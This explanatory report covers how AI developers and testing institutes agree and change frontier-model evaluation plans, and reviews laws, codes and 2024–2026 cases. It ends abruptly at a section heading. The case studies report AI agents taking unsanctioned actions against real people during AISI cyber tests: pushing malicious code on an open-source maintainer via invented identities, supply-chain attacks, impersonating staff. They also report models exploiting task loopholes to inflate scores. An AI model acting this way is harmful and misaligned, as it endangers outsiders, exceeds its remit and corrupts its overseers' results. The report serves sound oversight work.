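# How AI developers and testing institutes can jointly approve changes to an agreed evaluation plan

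## What an evaluation plan fixes and why it may need to change

An evaluation plan is a written agreement between a company that builds an AI model and an outside body that will test the model before release. It fixes which version the testers will examine, what access they will get, which tasks they will set, how they will score the answers, what a given score will mean, and when they will report. Such plans matter most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, which outside bodies test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Once testing starts, either side may find a reason to change the plan, such as a faulty task or a new launch date. Because some of these reasons are self-serving, the two sides need a way to tell them from the good ones during testing.

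### The parties

The developer builds and releases the model, and the testing institute is an outside body. Some institutes are part of governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while others are nonprofits or companies, such as METR and Irregular. Executives rely on the result to decide whether to release the model, and officials rely on it to judge what it means for public safety. Both groups read the conclusion but seldom see the logs, so they have no way to notice a change that the report leaves out.

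The developer usually has more bargaining power than the institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers take part voluntarily and hold much of the contractual leverage, and that an institute hoping for access to the next model may feel pressure to soften its findings on the current one. Time is also limited, because the test window, which runs from the institute's first access to the date its findings are due, rarely exceeds a few weeks.

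Test results can serve as evidence in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For cyber risks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) identifies ways a model could do harm, chooses tasks to represent them, fixes the test settings, and uses the results to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Changing the tasks or settings therefore changes what the results can show.

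### The parts of a plan

Developers and institutes seldom publish their plans, but published results show what a plan has to settle. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview tried to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A plan for a test like this has nine parts.

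- The checkpoint is the saved version of the model that the institute tests, which may differ from the one the developer releases. The results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* come from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested for its April report.
- Access covers what the institute may do with the checkpoint, including whether the developer switches off the safeguards that block harmful requests. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results describe underlying ability and not what a member of the public could get from the product.
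- The tasks are the problems the model has to solve. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for them.
- Elicitation is the effort that goes into drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit.
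- The harness is the software that runs the tasks, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.
- Scoring turns the runs into a result. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and a plan has to say beforehand which figure counts.
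- Thresholds give the score a meaning. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The plan has to translate wording like that into scores on particular tests.
- Stopping rules settle when a run ends and when the whole test must halt. A token limit can end a run. For a halt, the plan needs something like the decision in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), where the institute describes pausing its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people.
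- Reporting covers who sees the findings, when, and who may publish them. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) oblige outside testers to get the company's written approval before they publish.

Some of these parts stay partly open on purpose. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says that the institute approved its methods, its scoring and a draft of its report before it started work on a model. The institute called this preregistration, the scientific practice of committing to a method before collecting data. It committed to a procedure for elicitation but not to the final prompts and settings, which testers can only work out once they have access to the model.

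Only some adjustments count as changes to the plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, offers a workable boundary in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside testers. It advises testers to tune their prompts on one portion of the tasks, typically 70 to 80 percent, keep the other 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score, and record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect. Tuning on the first portion is ordinary work under the plan, but retuning after seeing the reserved tasks is a change to the plan and usually a bad idea.

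### Five kinds of change

The Network also suggests version numbers for tests, with separate digits for a new design, a smaller adjustment and a bug fix. These show the size of a change, but what the change affects and who stands to gain are more useful for deciding who should approve it. The developer benefits from a low score in a test for dangerous abilities, because a high score can mean delay or expensive safeguards, but from a high score in a test of the safeguards themselves. The institute may gain attention from a striking finding, but its need for future access gives it a reason to be cautious.

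Developers and testing institutes accept corrections of errors more readily than any other change. OpenAI lists missing files, unreliable tools and wrong answer keys among the faults testers should expect. But a developer has more reason to look for faults that raised a worrying score, and an institute for faults that lowered it, so a series of honest corrections can still bias the result. In the worst case, someone relabels an unwelcome success as a glitch. Even a proper correction can change a result substantially. METR's raw results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, meaning that METR would expect the model to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person that long. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

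Requests to add a test usually come from the institute, after an early result has surprised it. AISI's 2024 approach allowed for this by running quick automated tests first and following up worrying results with slower work with human experts. Brundage and colleagues also want testers to be free to adjust their scope, since a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a commitment while severe risks go unexamined. But a badly chosen addition takes days away from the planned tests, and a tester who keeps adding tests will eventually get a false alarm. If each extra test had a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests would produce at least one about 40 percent of the time. Developers can also misuse additions, by proposing very hard tasks that the model is sure to fail and that lower its average score.

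Institutes also ask to drop or replace tests that have become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber problems on every attempt, so AISI could not use the suite to measure how much further the model's ability went. AISI has since built a series of harder ranges (simulated networks). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A developer is more likely to want to drop a test because it takes too long or touches confidential material. If the parties drop the wrong test, they lose evidence about the area where the model may be most dangerous, and readers of a final report that lists only the remaining tests will not know that evidence is missing. The harm from a poor replacement is less obvious,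 but it prevents a valid comparison with earlier models.

Changes to scoring or to a threshold deserve the most suspicion, because they can reverse the conclusion without any new evidence and whichever side dislikes the result will want them. Suppose a plan had set the danger threshold at 3 completions of "The Last Ones" in 10 attempts. Mythos Preview would have reached it in April, but if someone had then raised the threshold to 5, the same runs would have counted as reassuring. The choice of measure can matter just as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate for one set of cyber tasks and, for another, the number of challenges that the model solved at least once. Both measures are respectable, but they can give very different figures. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in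 ten independent attempts.

Both sides may ask to change access or dates. The developer may deliver the checkpoint late or bring the launch forward, and the institute may ask for more days or for a version without safeguards. When such a change reduces elicitation, the model scores lower and looks weaker than it is. The effect can be large. OpenAI notes that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59 percent. Lost access is harder to spot than a missing test, because every planned test still appears in the report.

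### When the model changes

A developer may also change the model itself during the test window. The institute then has to repeat at least some of the tests, even if both parties agree on new wording for the plan, because the earlier runs used a version the developer will not release. A change in scoring often requires no new runs, because the institute can rescore the logs it already has.

AISI concluded from testing two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. The checkpoint it tested for its April report finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be chance, but AISI took the results on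 both ranges together as a real gain.

Brundage and colleagues say that model updates during the test period are a practical obstacle for outside testers because they invalidate earlier results. Testers may not know of a change, since some providers switch to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. The paper proposes attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which people will use the model. If any of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change should count as material. AISI faced the same problem in 2024 when it considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, and called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question.

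The parties to a plan should therefore record a new checkpoint as a change of model, list the results it puts in doubt, and agree which tests to repeat, rather than simply approving it as a change of date or access.

### Two opposite failures

A process for approving changes can fail by letting people change the plan to fit the results. A version of this in science is p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the wanted answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses about the strictest safeguard possible. The researchers tested their method on 14 existing models, registered the datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, and then ran the fixed protocol on six models that developers released later. They could not have fitted the plan to those results, because the models did not exist when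 they registered it.

Nobody can foresee everything a new model will do, so such a firm commitment risks the opposite failure, which is keeping a plan that everyone knows is broken. For years, for example, capping a model's token budget rarely changed the result of a test. According to AISI, that appears to have been changing in cyber tests since November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An institute that kept an old cap only because it was in the plan could declare a dangerous model harmless.

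However, a known limitation is not always a reason to change the plan. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its suite of narrow cyber problems, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do, because without the cap success rates are too high for it to calculate the trend it wants to track. The cap suits a comparison between models over time, but it could not be justified in a plan meant to find the most a model can do.

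Brundage and colleagues warn that standards can be so rigid that testing becomes box-ticking, or so loose that companies are tempted to shop for a favourable opinion. They recommend both preregistration and letting testers adjust the scope as they go. These recommendations are compatible if the plan states in advance what may still change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting on AI tests, includes a question about which deviations from the registered thresholds and decision rules are allowed or documented.

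Even so, a claim that a task is broken can lead to either failure. It helps to know whether the decision to change the plan was results-blind, meaning that the people who made it had not seen the results the change could affect. Results-blind decisions are hard to arrange in a short test, because the person best placed to recognise a fault has often found it by reading the results.

### Who does what

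A change request is a written proposal to alter the plan that states the reason for the change. Handling a request involves four roles. The proposer writes it, and the reviewer checks whether the stated fault is real and which results the change would affect. The decider accepts or refuses the request. The recorder enters the request, the decision and the reasons in the change log, a dated record that includes refusals. In a small team, one person may well hold two of these roles, but if the proposer is also the decider, the other side has no protection.

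Three arrangements can fill the decider's role, alone or in combination:

- A change board is a standing group with members from both sides that meets to accept or refuse change requests.
- An independent monitor is a person or panel, tied to neither side, who watches the testing and advises or decides on changes.
- A pre-agreed decision rule is a clause in the plan under which a stated event brings about a stated change without fresh approval, much as a worrying automated result triggered expert testing under AISI's 2024 approach.

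A board or a monitor can fail to decide a request before its time limit, so the plan also needs a default outcome for undecided requests. If the default is refusal, a side that likes the current plan can block the change by delaying, and if it is acceptance, the side asking for the change can get it approved the same way.

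## What current AI testing agreements, codes and laws say about changes

Six public documents deal directly with how outside bodies test frontier models in the United States and Europe. None sets out a procedure for a developer and a testing institute to jointly change an agreed plan. They do cover some related matters, such as how long testers should have and what a company must publish when it rewrites its safety policy, and the parties to a plan could borrow from those rules.

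Only one of the six, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), is a statute. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a general account of how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers testing in much more detail. Developers choose whether to sign the code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a tool to help them comply with the EU's AI Act.

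The other four come from the US federal government and the AI industry. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with three developers in May 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. It set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models' hacking abilities before release. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports on a two-page accord that Trump and executives of six companies signed in September. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers that belong to the forum use outside testers.

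| Document | Who may change the testing | Who must agree | How fast | What someone must write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on the CAISI agreements | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| White House, Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials set the benchmarks and threshold; developers choose whether to take part | The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials | No limit for changes; government access lasts up to 30 days | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
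| Mascellino on the White House accord | No rule on test plans | No rule | No rule | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | The developer is responsible for the testing; no rule on altering a plan | Outside testers must permit any storage or analysis of their runs; no other consent rule | The EU's AI Office sees updated frameworks and model reports within 5 business days | How and why a framework or model report changed; how the relevant tests ran |
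| California Legislature, SB 53 | The developer may change its own framework; no rule on test plans | No outside approval | Publication within 30 days of a material change | The new framework and a justification; how far outside testers took part |
| Frontier Model Forum on members' practice | The developer chooses timing and depth; the tester chooses the methods in some assessments | No rule | No rule | Testers document their methods and limitations |

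### Agreements with unpublished terms

NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but did not include their text in the announcement. According to NIST, CAISI tests models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and staff from other parts of government may join the testing. The announcement's only reference to changes is that the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". That could mean that CAISI and a developer can alter a test informally, or that the agreements leave such details to a separate plan for each model. In either case, outsiders cannot tell whose consent a change needs.

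The parties have changed whole agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after their public release. By May 2026 the government and its existing partners had renegotiated their terms to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A shift in policy, as well as a technical fault, can therefore lead to new terms, which bears on the centre's independence. But two parties can renegotiate a general agreement between tests, when no result depends on the wording, whereas a change request during a test window arrives when a launch date is approaching and some of the results are already in.

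The centre has since been renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. Classified testing of cyber abilities has a separate scheme under Executive Order 14409. A developer may therefore have two US testing arrangements for the same model, and would have to agree any new checkpoint or date with both sets of officials.

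### A classified threshold

Trump's order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both.

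The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the process has the technical expertise and the standing to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. The federation concedes this would take more time and money.

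Combining these two powers matters more for changes to a plan than for a first decision. If the same official can move a threshold and then apply it, he can change what a result means after seeing it, and the order does not require him to record the change. Secrecy makes this harder to detect, since a developer cannot contest a change to a number it has never seen. One advantage of secrecy is that a developer that does not know the threshold cannot easily propose adjustments that would bring its model in just below it.

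Developers cannot veto the benchmarks, but they can decline to take part because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. This gives them influence over the scheme as a whole. In August 2026, a White House official would not say which metrics would apply, how results would be published or when the scheme would start, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that the government was still working these matters out with the companies. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had by then declared the framework final without releasing it. In a coalition letter on September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it. The public therefore cannot check whether the framework contains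 rules for changing a test.

### Who chooses the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's account suggests that the right to change a test should depend on the test's purpose. The forum's members use outside testers for three purposes. Some testers confirm the developer's own work, for instance by repeating its tests with identical prompts and scoring. Others probe the developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves, which the forum calls robustness assessment. A third group designs tests for the developer's internal use, supplying expertise the company lacks, such as in biology. In all three cases, the developer decides when to involve the testers and how deep the assessment should go.

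A tester repeating the developer's work needs to keep the prompts fixed, because changing them would make it a different test. But the Frontier Model Forum also reports that repetition can reveal a surprising sensitivity to minor changes in prompts, which is a good reason to try some variations. The tester could run the agreed version first and request the variations as an addition. In a robustness assessment, by contrast, the tester can switch methods without asking, unless the new method needs more days or deeper access, which the developer has to grant. Many plans will mix these purposes, so it would help to label each test with its purpose at the start.

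The forum presents all this as current practice, not as a standard. It recommends reviewing methods early enough to refine the designs, and calls for well-defined scopes of work when testers supplement a company's own staff. It does not describe how the two sides would change a scope they had already agreed.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires developers that sign the Code to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer searched early and failed to find a suitable evaluator. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. They may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

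This last rule is the only one in the six documents that requires the tester's consent. It is useful for handling changes because developer staff who have not looked at the runs are more likely to make results-blind requests. This protection is easily lost, however, because an institute that suspects a fault in the harness may need to let the developer's engineers examine the logs, and they would then know those results.

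Appendix 3.4 of the Code provides for corrections during testing. It calls for enough computing power to repeat runs and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". This focus on underestimates counters the developer's interest in a low score, but faults can also raise a score, as they did in METR's test of GPT-5.4. The Code does not specify who decides whether a supposed bug is real.

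It also offers a partial answer to the question of when a new checkpoint counts as the same model. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
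- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The Code uses these conditions to excuse some models from outside testing, but the reference model normally has to have completed a full risk assessment first, which a checkpoint halfway through its test has not done. The parties to a plan could still use the conditions to decide which tests to repeat. The second condition needs care, since a new checkpoint may score lower only because testers have had less time to learn how to prompt it.

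The European Commission may also test models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, draft EU rules would let the Commission demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the company's own employees have. The institute welcomed the draft partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over access. Under such rules, the Commission could use a legal power to widen its access during a test, whereas CAISI and private testers have to ask for wider access.

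### How long testers have

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and testing methods, not as a fixed minimum. The period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results, so a change in the last week leaves less time for the analysis.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still tend to get days of access rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer windows let testers debug and repeat their work, but acknowledge that they also take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release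 schedules. Slow decisions matter more in short windows, because waiting two working days for approval uses up 10 percent of a 20-day window but 40 percent of a five-day one.

Under Executive Order 14409, the government may have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together for early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the period as the 30 days before release, but the public launch may come later than the release to partners. Officials might therefore have time to finish a delayed test before the public can use the model, though the order does not guarantee them that time.

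The wording also gives the developer control over how long testing can last. "Up to" makes 30 days the maximum, and a developer that brings forward its release to trusted partners shortens the time left for testing. The order has no provision for an extension if a test breaks. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials could have absorbed a week's dispute over a scoring error fairly easily in 90 days, but it would take up almost a quarter of a 30-day window.

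### Explaining a change and agreeing to it

The clearest rules about changes concern company frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish material changes to their safety policies. Developers that sign the EU Code must attach a changelog to each new version of their framework, giving the version number and date and explaining how and why they changed it. They must give the EU's AI Office the update within five business days after it is confirmed.

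A duty to explain changes to a framework does not require a company to agree changes to one model's test plan with anyone. Suppose a company's framework commits it to extra safeguards for any model that can take over a defended computer network, and its test plan with an institute defines that ability as a set number of successes on a simulated network. If the company asks to raise that number halfway through the test, the framework's wording stays the same, so the company has no framework change to publish or justify.

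Conversely, the company could remove network attacks from its framework without asking the institute that was testing for them, and still comply with the publication rule by publishing its reasons. A 20-business-day test lasts about four weeks, so under a 30-day limit the company could publish those reasons after the institute's findings were due.

Both SB 53 and the EU Code also require reports on individual models, which come closer to the test itself. In California, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, no later than the day it deploys the model. The EU Code asks for considerably more in what it calls a Model Report:

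- all the results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that outside evaluators received
- any available reports by those evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings.

The AI Office could notice from such a report that testers had little access or that the elicitation was weak. It would struggle to notice that a planned test was never run, because the developer has to describe the tests it used, not the plan it started with. The Model Report's changelog covers only updates to the report itself. If someone later discovers a flaw that seriously undermines the evaluations, the developer must revise the report and explain the revision, but the model may already be on the market by then.

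Under the Code, a developer that deliberately alters a model in a way that calls for a new Model Report must finish the report and the underlying risk assessment before putting the altered model on the market. This guards against testing one version and selling a materially different one, but the developer makes the initial judgement about whether the difference is material.

Audits come later still. The White House accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee then receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Illinois's SB 315 provides for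 an annual audit. Auditors of either kind could examine a year's change logs and notice, for example, that a company had reported only faults that raised its models' danger scores, but they could not decide a request that needs an answer within days.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can give a change procedure legal weight by writing it into its framework. The law requires such developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to comply with what they write. It also forbids materially misleading statements about that compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that committed in its framework to seek an institute's written consent before changing an agreed threshold would therefore have a legal reason to do so, though California does not require that commitment.

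### What private contracts may contain

Some developers and institutes may already have a joint procedure in an unpublished agreement. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and testing organisations. It describes access as arranged through contracts or memoranda of understanding between the two sides, with ad hoc decisions and no shared international standard. Such a contract could easily include a clause on changes to the evaluation plan. OpenAI's right to approve what its testers publish could extend to their account of a disputed change.

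The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers on keeping records, but that advice gives the developer no part in decisions about changes. Charnock and colleagues mention AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and suggest that following emerging standards could help developers and testers agree on terms faster.

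Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers limit a tester's access to a defined task and make login credentials expire automatically. These are sensible protections against theft and misuse, but they would affect changes to an evaluation plan even if the contract had no terms on changes. An institute that wanted to add a test outside the defined task, or to work for three days after its credentials expired, would need the developer to reopen its access, so the developer would have a veto in practice.

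They also suggest contracts that require testers to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use abilities within a set number of hours of discovering them. The developer needs these warnings to protect the public, but each one reveals something about the results, so any later request to change the tests concerned is no longer results-blind. A plan with such a clause should therefore record the time of each warning, so that a reviewer can see which change requests came after it.

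## Cases in which frontier model tests changed course, 2024 to 2026

Most contracts between developers and testing institutes are private, but some changes to tests become public, usually through an accident, a leak to a newspaper or a candid system card (a developer's report on how it tested a new model). Six cases from 2025 and 2026 involve an emergency halt, a government that wanted to test first, a pause inside a developer, a replaced checkpoint, a model whose output suggested it might be in a test, and faulty task instructions. AISI's emergency halt is the best documented.

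### AISI halts its riskiest cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models across the two ranges in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run gave an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both were common practice in tests meant to find the most a model can do.

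Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

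On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the evaluation team began to review the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It says it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, but does not mention asking either company to approve the halt. Halting without their approval seems right, since a change board could hardly have met within the hour and any delay would have put outsiders at risk.

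Detection was much slower, as the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on a Saturday. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring caught the behaviour instead. A plan that lets testers stop a run immediately is of little use if nobody is watching for the event that should trigger the stop.

AISI kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold and committed to three changes before resuming them:

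- It would control internet access more tightly, and treat access as something that staff must justify each time and not as the default.
- It would monitor evaluations in real time, with the ability to flag or block actions outside the task.
- It would reassess the design of its evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

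On October 1, about nine weeks after the halt, AISI reported that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, another UK government body, had supported the work. Some tests presumably stayed on hold, and AISI described the changes as one phase of a longer programme.

AISI therefore wrote the conditions after the event and then judged for itself whether it had met them. As worded in August, they had no measurable pass mark. "Tighter" controls could mean a short list of permitted websites or a much longer one. AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the review was not one of the three conditions, and the two were still working out its scope. This does not mean that AISI restarted too early. It had good reasons to be careful, because it had just had to explain publicly how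 its agents came to target strangers. But an institute with a developer waiting for results would have had an obvious reason to interpret its own conditions generously.

Nine weeks is more than twice the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example length for a test. A developer whose test fell within the pause would have had to delay its release, skip the riskiest cyber tests, or use another tester. AISI's August account does not identify any developer in that position or explain what the institute did with the scores from the 122 runs.

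Some related work continued in a safer form. On September 28, three days before announcing the resumption, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated settings. It found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By early December, AISI was again publishing results from its hardest cyber range, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

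AISI followed its August account of the incident and a 35-page technical report with the October update and, on October 23, an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted a point in the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that earlier models needed such instructions. It still could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

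AISI had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had to propose a bad change for this problem to arise. The plan was kept for too long because the setting was standard and no event obliged anyone to review it. A plan could address this by requiring the institute to renew its permissions for each new model.

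It could also settle who warns outsiders. AISI notified GitHub, where the agents had acted, before publishing, and also contacted other affected parties. Other testers need to give such warnings too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during a third-party evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data.

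### Washington asks to test first

The British and American institutes used to test models together. They agreed to do so in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as late as July 2026.

In September 2026, the order in which governments tested new models became a political issue. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had not taken part in Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked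 both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The aim, according to a senior administration official who spoke to Politico, was to secure US systems before any partner received the models. A British official confirmed the report on September 25. The administration official also said US-first review was already policy for every new frontier model. If so, American officials must have finished reviewing earlier Anthropic models soon enough for AISI to test them before release, and a lack of time may have been part of the problem in September.

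It is unclear who decided to leave AISI out. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit its model. Politico later reported, according to Stan, that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the US government's request. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House had made a request, not an order, but the US government had earlier that year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had reason to take a request seriously.

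On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, whose story the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), had received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The two newspaper reports were seventeen days apart, but the restriction probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9. Neither government has said publicly why the policy changed or which tests AISI missed.

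The White House was not a party to any plan between AISI and a developer, yet it could decide whether the test took place. A change board would not have helped, because its members could only have voted on whether to comply. An independent monitor could have objected but would have had no power over the government.

One argument for the American position is that if a model can find serious flaws in the software that a country's hospitals and power companies use, officials there will want time to fix them before anyone else, including an ally, has the model. But if US officials used the first three weeks of a four-week period before a fixed launch date, AISI, as the second tester, would have only one week. The two governments could avoid this by testing in parallel, as they did in 2024, or the developer could postpone the launch.

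A plan cannot prevent an outside demand of this kind, but it can require the developer to record it in the change log like any other change request, including who made it, when, and which tests the institute could not run as a result. Readers of the final report would then know that AISI had not tested the model and who made that decision. In September, the public had to infer this from anonymous officials' statements and refusals to comment.

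### OpenAI pauses its own tests

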